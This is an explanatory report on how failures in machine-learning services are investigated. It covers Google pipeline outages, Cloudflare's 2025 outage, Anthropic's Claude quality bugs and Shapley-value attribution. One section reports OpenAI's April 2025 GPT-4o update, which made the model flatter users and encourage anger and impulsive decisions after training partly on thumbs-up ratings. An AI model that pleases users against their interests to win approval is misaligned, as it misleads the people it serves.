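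An outage could count toward both of McGlohon's percentages, so between 30 and 60 percent of the outages counted toward neither. The course notes mention schedulers that ran steps wrongly and a pipeline that joined data incorrectly. McGlohon lists overloaded machines, poorly checked releases and unexpected interactions between systems.

The pattern resembles Google's experience with software in general. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New program versions triggered 37 percent of the outages and configuration changes another 31 percent, while hardware triggered only 2 percent. Google's postmortem template separates the root cause from the trigger. The largest root-cause categories were software (41 percent), failures in the development process (20 percent) and complex system behavior (17 percent). Knight's failure would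 fit all three, so assigning it to only one category would leave out most of what its investigators needed to know.

### What the record can show

Papasian and Underwood's study is good evidence that engineers shouldn't automatically suspect the model when a machine-learning pipeline fails. It is weaker evidence about how often models go wrong, because people write postmortems only for failures they notice. Suppose a pipeline has 100 ordinary software faults and 100 machine-learning faults. If engineers notice 90 of the first kind and 40 of the second, machine learning accounts for 31 percent of the recorded outages but half of all the faults. Such an undercount is plausible because, according to the course notes, machine-learning systems "often fail silently".

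The study also can't show that machine learning is more reliable than the software around it. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 3,000 pipelines at Google and found that training took only 20 percent of the computing time. If a pipeline spends most of its time on other work, most of its failures will probably come from that work, even if machine learning is no more reliable. The division between machine-learning failures and ordinary ones is also debatable. According to the course notes, a server crash may count as an ordinary failure even if the model's heavy demand for computing power made it more likely.

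Google's pipelines were also unusual in size and staffing. In *Oversize Coffee Mugs, SLOs, and ML with Todd Underwood*, an interview on the Resilience in Action podcast, Underwood described a team of 12 or 13 reliability engineers who looked after systems running thousands of models for hundreds of other teams. The engineers could not know what each model was for. If they accidentally gave a fraud model incomplete data, it might detect no fraud, and its owner might take that as good news.

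Underwood therefore used a rule of thumb to decide who should investigate. If a model is bad the first time its developers train it, the problem is theirs. If it has trained well every day for two years and suddenly gets much worse, the infrastructure is more likely at fault, especially if five other teams' models get worse on the same day. The rule is sensible but does not settle who is responsible. In *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021) said it was "unsolved" whether model developers or reliability engineers should handle problems with model quality.

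Sometimes neither group has made a mistake. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes a fictional online yarn shop where customers complain about strange search results and revenue falls. The engineers suspect a broken or outdated model, but its configuration is stable and it has trained on recent data. They compare 100,000 searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier and find that customers are searching for different things. Warm weather has shifted demand to lighter yarn, but the shop's best supplier has run out of it, so the model can't recommend it. The comparison is useful, but Underwood criticizes the engineers for looking at customers' searches without first protecting their privacy.

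Looking for a recent change is harder when models change constantly. Xin and colleagues found that pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average and put about one in four of the new models into use. At those rates, an investigator starting a week after a failure would have about 49 new models to consider, about 12 of which went into use. Google's software automatically recorded which data and steps produced each model. Without such records, finding the model that made a particular decision could take longer than diagnosing the model.

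### What engineers said in interviews

Interviews can uncover problems that never led to a postmortem. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people building AI for uses such as cancer detection and landslide warnings. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers were looking for "data cascades", in which a problem with data causes further problems that compound over time. For example, some developers had trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when there were specks of dust on the images.

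Ninety-two percent of those interviewed had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3 percent reported two or more in a single project. These figures are compatible with Google's 30 percent because they count people instead of failures. Someone who had dealt with twenty failures would be among the 92 percent even if only one began with bad data. The interviewers also asked specifically about data quality, which probably brought more of these cases to mind. The two studies may also classify the same event differently. For example, incorrectly joined data could start a data cascade, but the course notes put it among the outages not directly related to machine learning.

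For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers from different companies. At many of these companies, engineers took turns being on call for a week or two and wrote incident reports on the problems they fixed. Automatic data checks produced so many false alarms that engineers ignored most of them. One engineer estimated that 90 percent of alerts needed no immediate action. If a model has 300 features and the check on each gives a false alarm one day in a hundred, an on-call engineer will get about 42 false alarms in two weeks. Knight's staff had a similar problem with the emails that arrived before the market opened.

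The study also shows how repairs add technical debt. One engineer's model failed to recognize the name of Egypt's president because people spell it in many ways. Relabeling the training data would have taken too long, so the engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings. Another team blocked any chatbot reply that mentioned a time, because the model might invent a shop's opening hours. Such rules accumulate, and one engineer considered it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved. Old rules can later cause the same trouble as the car-loan team's correction.

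Most of the bugs the engineers described had happened to only one of them. One had forgotten to remove apostrophes from text, and another found that the value used to fill in missing data had become corrupted. A list of past causes, like Google's, may therefore not help much with the next failure. The engineers relied more on common symptoms, such as a model performing much worse in use than in testing, and on comparing groups of customers to see where errors were concentrated. Some bugs had no visible symptoms. In one case, someone had swapped two variables in the training code, but accuracy stayed high, and a colleague found the mistake only by reading the code.

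The study had only 18 participants, all volunteers, so it can't be used to estimate how common these practices are. But its cases from outside Google support Sculley and colleagues' account. The study also reports that engineers often take on technical debt knowingly because a quick fix keeps the service running.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. One of its products, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person. The model depends on a file that lists its features. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network.

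At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare began changing database permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables. One query requested a table's columns by table name without specifying a database, so it began returning duplicates along with the usual columns. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the model used about 60 features and that its software allowed at most 200. The new file exceeded this limit and crashed the software. Cloudflare's account doesn't explain how the file grew so large, since doubling 60 gives only 120. The query must have returned many more columns than the model used, or more than two copies of some.

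Visitors to many websites began seeing error pages shortly before 11:30. Several clues then pointed engineers in the wrong direction.

| What engineers saw | What they suspected | Actual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The network failed, recovered and failed again | An attack, since internal faults rarely come and go | Only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated |
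| Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside systems, also went down | An attacker targeting both | Coincidence |
| Errors in Workers KV, a storage service | A fault in that service | It relied on the software that was crashing |

Cloudflare had also seen a series of large attacks in the preceding weeks, which made this explanation more believable. Its engineers were not confident that the feature file was responsible until 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors. They stopped the system from producing new files, tested an older one and sent it across the network by 14:30. Most services recovered, though some took until 17:06.

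Like Knight, Cloudflare went back to an earlier version, but this time it worked, because the old file was still valid and engineers had stopped the query that would have replaced it five minutes later. During the outage, Cloudflare's diagnostic tools had also slowed responses by automatically collecting extra information about each error, which used a lot of computing power.

In an older version of Cloudflare's software, which some customers still used, the fault gave every request a bot score of zero instead of causing a crash. Websites that blocked suspected bots would therefore have turned away many real people. If all of Cloudflare's customers had been using that version, no wave of error pages would have alerted its engineers.

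Papasian and Underwood would probably have classified this outage as unrelated to machine learning, since it began with a database change and the model's predictions were not at fault. But the query existed only to supply the model, and it depended on database behavior that another team could change. Sculley and colleagues had described this kind of unstable data dependency ten years earlier, including changes that, like this one, were meant as improvements.

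Cloudflare published its postmortem the same day, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* praised it. The company promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks files from customers, and to add more ways to switch features off quickly. Unlike Knight's narrow repairs after its loss in October 2011, these measures would help against any bad file, but they would not help a database engineer find out which queries depend on a permission before changing it.

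Some methods examine such interactions. Google's reliability engineers have adopted Leveson's STAMP and use CAST to investigate incidents, according to an article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals.

### Debt in systems built on language models

Large language models change the older problems because many companies now rent a model from a supplier instead of training one. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, point out that a system called GPT-4o at 4:18 p.m. may not be the same system at 6:16 p.m. The supplier may have replaced the model, added a safety filter or rewritten the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request). A company that rents the model depends on all of these but usually can't see them, and it can't keep a fixed version unless the supplier offers one.

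Testing a new version is also harder. Engineers can ask it a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with the old ones, but a different answer may be just as good. If the expected answer to "How many legs do humans have?" is "two", a model that also mentions people who have lost a leg will fail the test. Murphy and Underwood report that Microsoft used language models to judge the output of other language models, and also checked whether enough employees had clicked a thumbs-up button. They add that few other companies have enough staff for the second method.

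Many companies do not monitor for such problems. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey by the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning, in which half of the responding machine-learning practitioners did not monitor their models' performance in use. Their article is based on experience rather than a count of outages like the one for Google's pipeline, so it can't show which of these problems cause the most failures.

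Engineers also may not know what to restore after a failure. With ordinary software, they can usually return to the previous version of the program. In a language-model service, the model, its data, its instructions and the program that runs them may all have changed, and reverting only one could create a combination that nobody has tested. Retraining a large model can take months and cost millions of dollars. Even a new system prompt may need days or weeks of testing while customers continue to use the faulty version.

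## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025: finding why an AI service got worse

When a rented language model starts giving worse answers, users often suspect the supplier of quietly switching to a cheaper model. In April 2024, the programmer Willison (2024) quoted Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replying to such complaints. Clinton wrote that the model file never changed, that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same copy, and that Anthropic saw nowhere that "drift could happen".

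In August 2025, faults in the servers and software that ran Claude made its answers worse for many users. Quality fell without a crash or an error message, which is called silent degradation. OpenAI had a different problem that April, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Both companies published postmortems.

### Three faults at once

Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* on September 17, 2025. The company offers Claude through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. It runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own adjustments, but Anthropic aims for the same quality on all of them. Its larger, medium and smaller models are called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

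| Fault | Began | Anthropic's fix | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | From September 4 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Wrong settings on TPU servers | August 25 | By September 2 | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Compiler fault on TPUs | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word |

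The routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests of ordinary length to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version of the model, which could take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Anthropic did not explain why those servers handled the requests less well. The error affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests affected peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

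The two TPU faults did not affect Amazon's or Google's platforms. Anthropic did not say what share of requests either fault affected, so outsiders can't tell which of the three faults did the most damage.

### A repair that exposed another fault

The compiler fault had been present since at least December 2024. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and other software picks one at random, ignoring the least likely. That December, Anthropic's engineers noticed that this software sometimes dropped the most probable token on TPUs, even when they had set it to always choose that token, and they added a workaround.

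They later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip, moved some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one step sets the cut-off at 0.4012 and another compares the rounded value with it, the most likely token falls below the cut-off and is dropped.

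On August 26 the engineers released code that removed this mismatch. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the software was using a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. Though its errors should have affected only unlikely candidates, under some conditions it returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding this second fault for eight months. In the earlier example, the car-loan team's correction caused trouble in much the same way after the risk team improved its model.

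Engineers struggled to reproduce the fault because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The result depended on how many requests a chip was processing together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers eventually reduced the problem to a short program, which Anthropic noted gave correct results on ordinary processors. This suggested that the fault was in the TPU software, so they sent the program to the compiler team. Meanwhile, they switched Claude to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens so that they did not have to wait for a compiler fix.

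### Why users' reports conflicted

The routing was "sticky", meaning that after one message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages would probably go there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send ten messages, and 10 percent of all messages go to the wrong servers. If each message is routed independently, about 650 people get at least one bad answer, but hardly anyone gets mostly bad ones. If everyone stays on one server, 100 people get ten bad answers and 900 get none. Claude's routing was closer to the second case, so a programmer could find Claude unusable while a colleague noticed nothing. The 30 percent figure doesn't distinguish people who had one bad answer from people who had days of them.

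Reports also varied by model, platform and date, and Anthropic published its diagnosis in stages. Willison (2025) quoted a notice from late August that Opus 4.1 had got worse for 56.5 hours after an update to the software that runs the models. Anthropic had reversed the update for that model. It announced two further bugs on September 9 in the status log *Model output quality* (2025), and three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

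The dates suggest that the Opus 4.1 problem was the fault with the TPU settings. If so, Anthropic removed it from Opus on August 28 but left it on Sonnet 4 until September 2. Engineers also dealt with the compiler fault in stages. They first saw it in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4, then did the same for Opus 3 on September 12 after noticing that users' complaints about that model matched the fault. They reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a sensible precaution but never reproduced the fault there, so it is unclear whether that model had two faults or three.

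### What an average hides

Before releasing a change, Anthropic's engineers ran benchmarks and safety tests, tried the model themselves and gave the new version to a small group. These checks missed the decline users were reporting. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A stray character halfway through a task may not change the final answer, which is usually all a benchmark scores.

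An average also hides a fault that affects a small share of requests, as it would have hidden Equifax's scoring error. Suppose Claude answers 80 percent of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60 percent on the wrong ones. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls to 79.84 percent; if 16 percent do, it falls to 76.8 percent. Scores on 1,000 new questions typically vary by about 1.3 points by chance, so engineers couldn't detect the smaller drop, and even the larger one could be due to chance. But if they sent just 100 questions to each group of servers, they would see a gap of about 20 points, roughly three times what chance would usually produce.

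Differences between machines add to the noise. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing only the hardware or the number of questions processed together shifted one small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9 percent. Claude may vary less, but the result shows why a lower score on a different machine is weak evidence of a fault.

Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read failed conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. Without the conversation, engineers can't rerun the failed request from a user's general complaint about bad answers. Anthropic kept the rules and promised better tools for investigating the feedback that users choose to send.

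Anthropic also had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but engineers did not immediately connect the two because the change was routine. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the systems that serve customers. Tests on a separate copy of the model would never have passed through the faulty routing.

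### Reactions to Anthropic's account

Before the full postmortem, the blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) accused Anthropic of either rushing out new usage limits and then scrambling to fix the resulting quality problems, or deliberately lowering quality to manage demand. It called for change logs, routing percentages and exact release times. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its postmortem then gave many of the dates and some of the percentages. These fit the company's explanation well, but outsiders could not check them against its records. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, appreciated the detail but called it "the minimum level of transparency".

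Other engineers criticized the remedies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests", small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Hearn objected that Anthropic planned to rely even more on evaluations of the whole model. His objection is fair for the compiler fault, since it would take little effort to check that the approximate method always keeps the most likely token. But the fault appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations, so a test of that code alone might have passed.

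Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether using three kinds of chip justified the harm to customers and the slower development. Two of the faults arose on only one kind of chip, but Anthropic did not link the routing error to differences between the chips. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, who had earlier studied Google's outages, apologized for "a rough summer" that had also included capacity problems.

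### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

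To train these updates, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

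Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose training favors a frank answer over a flattering one by 4 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance 1.5 points toward flattery. After two changes, the frank answer still leads by 1 point. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.5, and training starts to reward flattery. Removing any one change would prevent this, so all three pass the counterfactual test even though none is broken. This is an example of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described.

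OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to test math, coding, personality and the like, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

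The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy. Managers had to weigh this unease against good results, and they released the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the unease was too vague to show what to measure, and someone may dislike almost any update. Still, testers could have followed it up with a small extra test, showing the model the same weak business plan twice, once from a user who was proud of it and once from a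 user who had doubts, and checking whether its verdict changed.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests look good. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but said it would announce small updates in the future.

Users had wanted an explanation sooner. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user called the model's behavior manipulation and complained that there was "no accountability". A few days after the release, OpenAI blamed the behavior on too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this first account "relatively thin" but compared the later, longer one to a good outage postmortem.

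Even in its longer account, OpenAI offered only a hypothesis about the cause, calling it an "early assessment" and writing that each change "may have played a part". Restoring the old model showed that the update was responsible, but not which parts of it. To test every combination of the three changes, engineers would need to compare eight versions of the model, most of which they would probably have to train specially.

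### Defects and combinations

Anthropic could say what the component behind each fault should have done, and it could repair the code. A short request should have gone to an ordinary server, and the search for likely tokens should have kept the most likely one. OpenAI could not describe its problem this way, because the feedback signal worked as its designers intended and might improve a different update. OpenAI therefore had to change how it decided what to release.

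The difference between the two cases is one of degree. Anthropic's routing error did limited harm until the traffic change, and its compiler fault stayed hidden until someone removed the workaround. OpenAI also had a fairly specific defect, the lack of a sycophancy test, but it was in the review process rather than the model.

OpenAI recognized its problem within two days of completing the release, while Anthropic's routing error lasted a month before engineers began to fix it. One likely reason is that ChatGPT's users all got the same new model, so their complaints were consistent and staff had an obvious update to suspect. OpenAI could also restore the old version before it understood the cause. Anthropic's three faults overlapped, so fixing one did not stop complaints about the others.

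### Coding agents: the same gaps in 2026

Later investigations often found both defects and harmful combinations. In autumn 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team found no single large fault. The team attributed the complaints to several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behavior, some of which were encouraged by new features such as compaction, which shortens the history of a long session so that the agent can continue. AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reported that in May 2026, after further complaints, Codex's lead, Thibault Sottiaux, announced that the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" a decline in GPT-5.5.

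Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes problems more like its own in 2025, with three changes again affecting different users at different times. On March 4 Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 26 it introduced a bug that made the agent lose its earlier reasoning. On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction limiting the length of Claude's replies. It reversed or fixed these changes on April 7, 10 and 20.

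The forgetting bug came from an attempt to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Some users saw Claude repeat itself and make odd decisions. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic thinks the same bug caused this, because each deletion made the system reprocess text that it would normally have stored.

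The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one running only inside the company, also hid it from engineers. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They later gave the faulty code to two versions of Claude. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had related code from other parts of the system, while Opus 4.6 did not.

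Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the limit on length. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and measured each line's effect with a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for two models. Anthropic wrote that the instruction had hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". The problem with OpenAI's update similarly involved combined changes.

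Some of the detection gaps from 2025 had returned. Early complaints again looked like normal variation, and Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. The more sensitive tests Anthropic had promised in 2025 might not have caught the forgetting bug either, because a test can trigger it only if it includes a break of an hour. Anthropic now promised that more staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would test every system prompt change on each model and release risky changes gradually.

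The March 4 change also complicates Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models. The model stayed the same, and a message in the program explained the new setting. But Anthropic's tests had shown that the setting slightly lowered intelligence in exchange for speed, and most users kept the default. Users who felt that Claude Code had become less capable were right, and Anthropic had chosen the setting that caused it. Willison (2026) also concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" in the software around the models.

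On April 2 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 234,760 actions by Claude Code in 6,852 sessions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She argued that Claude Code had become worse in February. None of Anthropic's three changes began before March 4, so they can't explain a decline in February. Either she dated the decline too early or something else caused it.

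LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need information during an incident, not a detailed explanation weeks later. It said Anthropic had "silently degraded" the product for seven weeks. That description overlooks the message about the March 4 setting but is fair for the other two changes. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the technical causes "in full".

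Software from another company can also cause a silent fault. LiteLLM makes a program that passes requests from applications to model suppliers. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how two releases of this program disrupted Claude Code sessions running through Amazon's platform between July 4 and 10, 2026. The platform normally stores text it has already processed so that customers don't pay full price for it again. Among customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that could use stored text fell from about 90 percent to between 25 and 45 percent, and daily spending doubled or tripled. Claude's answers were as good as before, so even a perfect test of their quality would not have detected the fault.

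## Dividing a failure among components: the arithmetic and the tests on AI agents

OpenAI concluded that several changes together had made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, but it did not establish how much each change contributed. If a system's owner can still run the old and new versions of every component, they can measure this by swapping in the new versions separately and in combination. The measurements are simple, but dividing the failure among the components also requires choosing how to count each one's contribution.

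Suppose a lender approved 62 percent of applicants in March and 44 percent in June, a fall of 18 points. Between those months, a vendor changed the data feed, the lender's data scientists replaced the scoring model, and its credit committee raised the cut-off. An analyst runs the same 10,000 applications through every combination of old and new components, so a change in who applies can't affect the results.

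| New components | Fall in approvals, in points |
|---|---|
| Feed | 10 |
| Model | 2 |
| Cut-off | 5 |
| Feed and model | 16 |
| Feed and cut-off | 14 |
| Model and cut-off | 6 |
| All three | 18 |

The three separate effects add up to 17 points, close enough to 18 that an analyst might miss the interactions between the changes. The new feed and the new model together reduce approvals by 16 points, four more than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps the new feed records some missing incomes as zero and the new model gives income more weight. The effects of the feed and the cut-off overlap slightly, because either change alone would exclude some of the same applicants.

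These interactions make each component's share depend on the order in which the analyst swaps them.

| Order of swapping | Feed | Model | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed, model, cut-off | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Feed, cut-off, model | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Model, feed, cut-off | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Model, cut-off, feed | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Cut-off, feed, model | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Cut-off, model, feed | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 11.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

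Using accurate measurements, the data scientists could report that their model caused a loss of 1 point, and the vendor could reply that the same model caused a loss of 6.

### Shapley values

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among players. For the feed, the average is (10 + 10 + 14 + 12 + 9 + 12) / 6. In general, let v(S) be the fall when only the components in the set S are new, and let n be the number of components. Component i's Shapley value is the sum, over every set S that excludes i, of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S plus i) − v(S)]. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

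Shapley values add up to the total loss. A component that never makes a difference gets nothing, and two components that always make the same difference get equal shares. Shapley proved that no other rule has these properties and also makes each component's share of two combined losses equal to the sum of its shares of the separate losses.

A Shapley value averages a component's effect over many combinations, but a manager deciding what to repair needs its effect in the pipeline as it now stands. Restoring the old feed would recover 12 points, restoring the old model 4, and restoring the old cut-off only 2, although the cut-off has a larger Shapley share than the model. Restoring the cut-off would recover so little because the new feed and model would still reduce approvals by 16 points.

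Shapley values don't measure fault either. The committee raised the cut-off to refuse more people, so its 3.7 points may reflect a policy working as intended. The shares also depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between components. If the model and the cut-off count as one component because the lender owns both, the vendor's share falls from about 11.2 points to 11 and the lender's rises from about 6.8 to 7. The difference is small here, but two companies dividing a large compensation bill would have reason to dispute it.

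The number of combinations doubles with each component. Three components give eight combinations, including the one in which everything is old, and ten give 1,024. When there are many components, analysts usually average over a random sample of orders. This lender has a harder problem, because it can run its own old model but can't run the vendor's old feed unless the vendor kept a working copy.

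### Simulated repairs

A swap test requires an earlier version that worked, and some components never had one. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues used people to simulate better versions of the components in a system that captioned photographs. One component listed words for what the picture showed, another turned the words into candidate sentences, and a third ranked the sentences.

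Paid workers corrected one component's output, for example by deleting an object that was not in the photograph. The researchers then ran the remaining components on the corrected output and had people judge the new caption. This let them estimate how much a better component would improve the system before anyone built that component. They also found that correcting one component could make the final caption worse, because of faults in later components. A bank could see the same effect when it improves a risk model whose errors another team already corrects for.

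Captions suit this method because almost anyone can see whether a photograph contains a dog. The method would work better for the lender's data feed than for its model, because nobody can tell an applicant's true chance of default by reading the application.

### Working from records alone

Some investigators can't run any of the components but have data from before and after a change. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues developed a method for this situation in *Why Did the Distribution Change?* (2021). The analyst first draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The analyst then estimates from the data how each variable behaves given its causes, before and after the change. Finally, the analyst swaps the old behavior for the new in the calculation instead of in the pipeline, and uses Shapley values to divide the total change.

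Suppose that last year 20 percent of applicants were new to credit. The lender approved 30 percent of them and 80 percent of everyone else, or 70 percent overall. This year 40 percent of applicants are new to credit, and the lender approves 20 percent of them and still 80 percent of everyone else, so the overall rate is 56 percent. The change in applicants alone would have lowered the rate to 60 percent, and the change in treatment alone would have lowered it to 68 percent. The change in applicants therefore accounts for 10 points of the drop if it is counted first and 12 if it is counted second, an average of 11. The change in treatment accounts for 2 points if it is counted first and 4 if it is counted second, an average of 3.

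The answer depends heavily on the graph. If an advertising campaign attracted newcomers with lower incomes, an unchanged model might approve fewer of them. An analyst who left income out of the graph would wrongly attribute the drop in approvals to the lender's treatment of applicants rather than to their lower incomes.

*Causal Structure-Based Root Cause Analysis of Outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to single unusual events. It scores an event by the logarithm of its rarity. With base-2 logarithms, a day so bad that it happens once in 1,024 days scores 10. Suppose the feed and the model both behaved oddly that day. If the analyst fixes the feed's odd behavior and lets the model vary as usual, days that bad happen one time in four, which scores 2. The feed therefore accounts for 8 of the 10 units and the model for the other 2. If the analyst starts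 with the model instead, the model accounts for 1 unit and the feed for 9. Averaging the two orders gives 8.5 for the feed and 1.5 for the model.

This calculation requires equations that separate each variable's random variation from the effects of its causes. Both methods also assume that no unrecorded factor affects several variables at once and that the graph contains no loops. An analyst could study a feedback loop like the one in the flash crash only by treating the prices and orders at each moment as separate variables. In a pipeline with many owners, drawing a reliable graph may take up most of the investigation, since companies often don't know who supplies their suppliers.

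### The decisive error in a team of AI agents

In some systems, several AI agents with different roles work on one task. A planner might give instructions to a searcher, whose results go to another agent for calculation and then to a checker. If a run of 50 steps fails, any of the steps could be the cause, and there is no earlier version of step 12, for example, to swap back in. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one invented fact or misdirected message can spread through later rounds and make it hard to tell where the failure began.

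Researchers who study failure attribution, the task of assigning a failure to particular components or steps, usually look for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Suppose a user asks how much a company's sales grew from 2022 to 2023. At step 2, the planner tells the searcher to find the figures for 2023 and 2024. The searcher finds them at step 4, a third agent correctly calculates the growth from those figures at step 6, and the checker approves the answer at step 8.

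Correcting the planner's instruction at step 2 would have produced the right answer, but so would a searcher that caught the wrong years at step 4 or a checker that compared the answer with the question at step 8. All three steps pass the counterfactual test, and the definition selects step 2 only because it came first. That choice is useful to someone who wants to improve the planner, but the checker, left unchanged, will probably miss the next mistake too.

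The definition selects no error when either of two errors alone would have ruined the answer. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by selecting the correction that would reduce the failure most. In one case, agents had to find the character missing from a line of code. One agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, another passed them on at step 9, and a third made up a solution at step 12. The agents answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick. *DCFA* selected step 12 because correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped without fully resolving the failure. A system owner who acted on that label alone might leave the faulty search unrepaired.

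### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 transcripts from 127 multi-agent systems that failed at tasks such as finding information on websites. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each transcript. Of the transcripts, 126 come from automatically generated systems and average about nine steps. The other 58 come from hand-designed systems and average about 52 steps.

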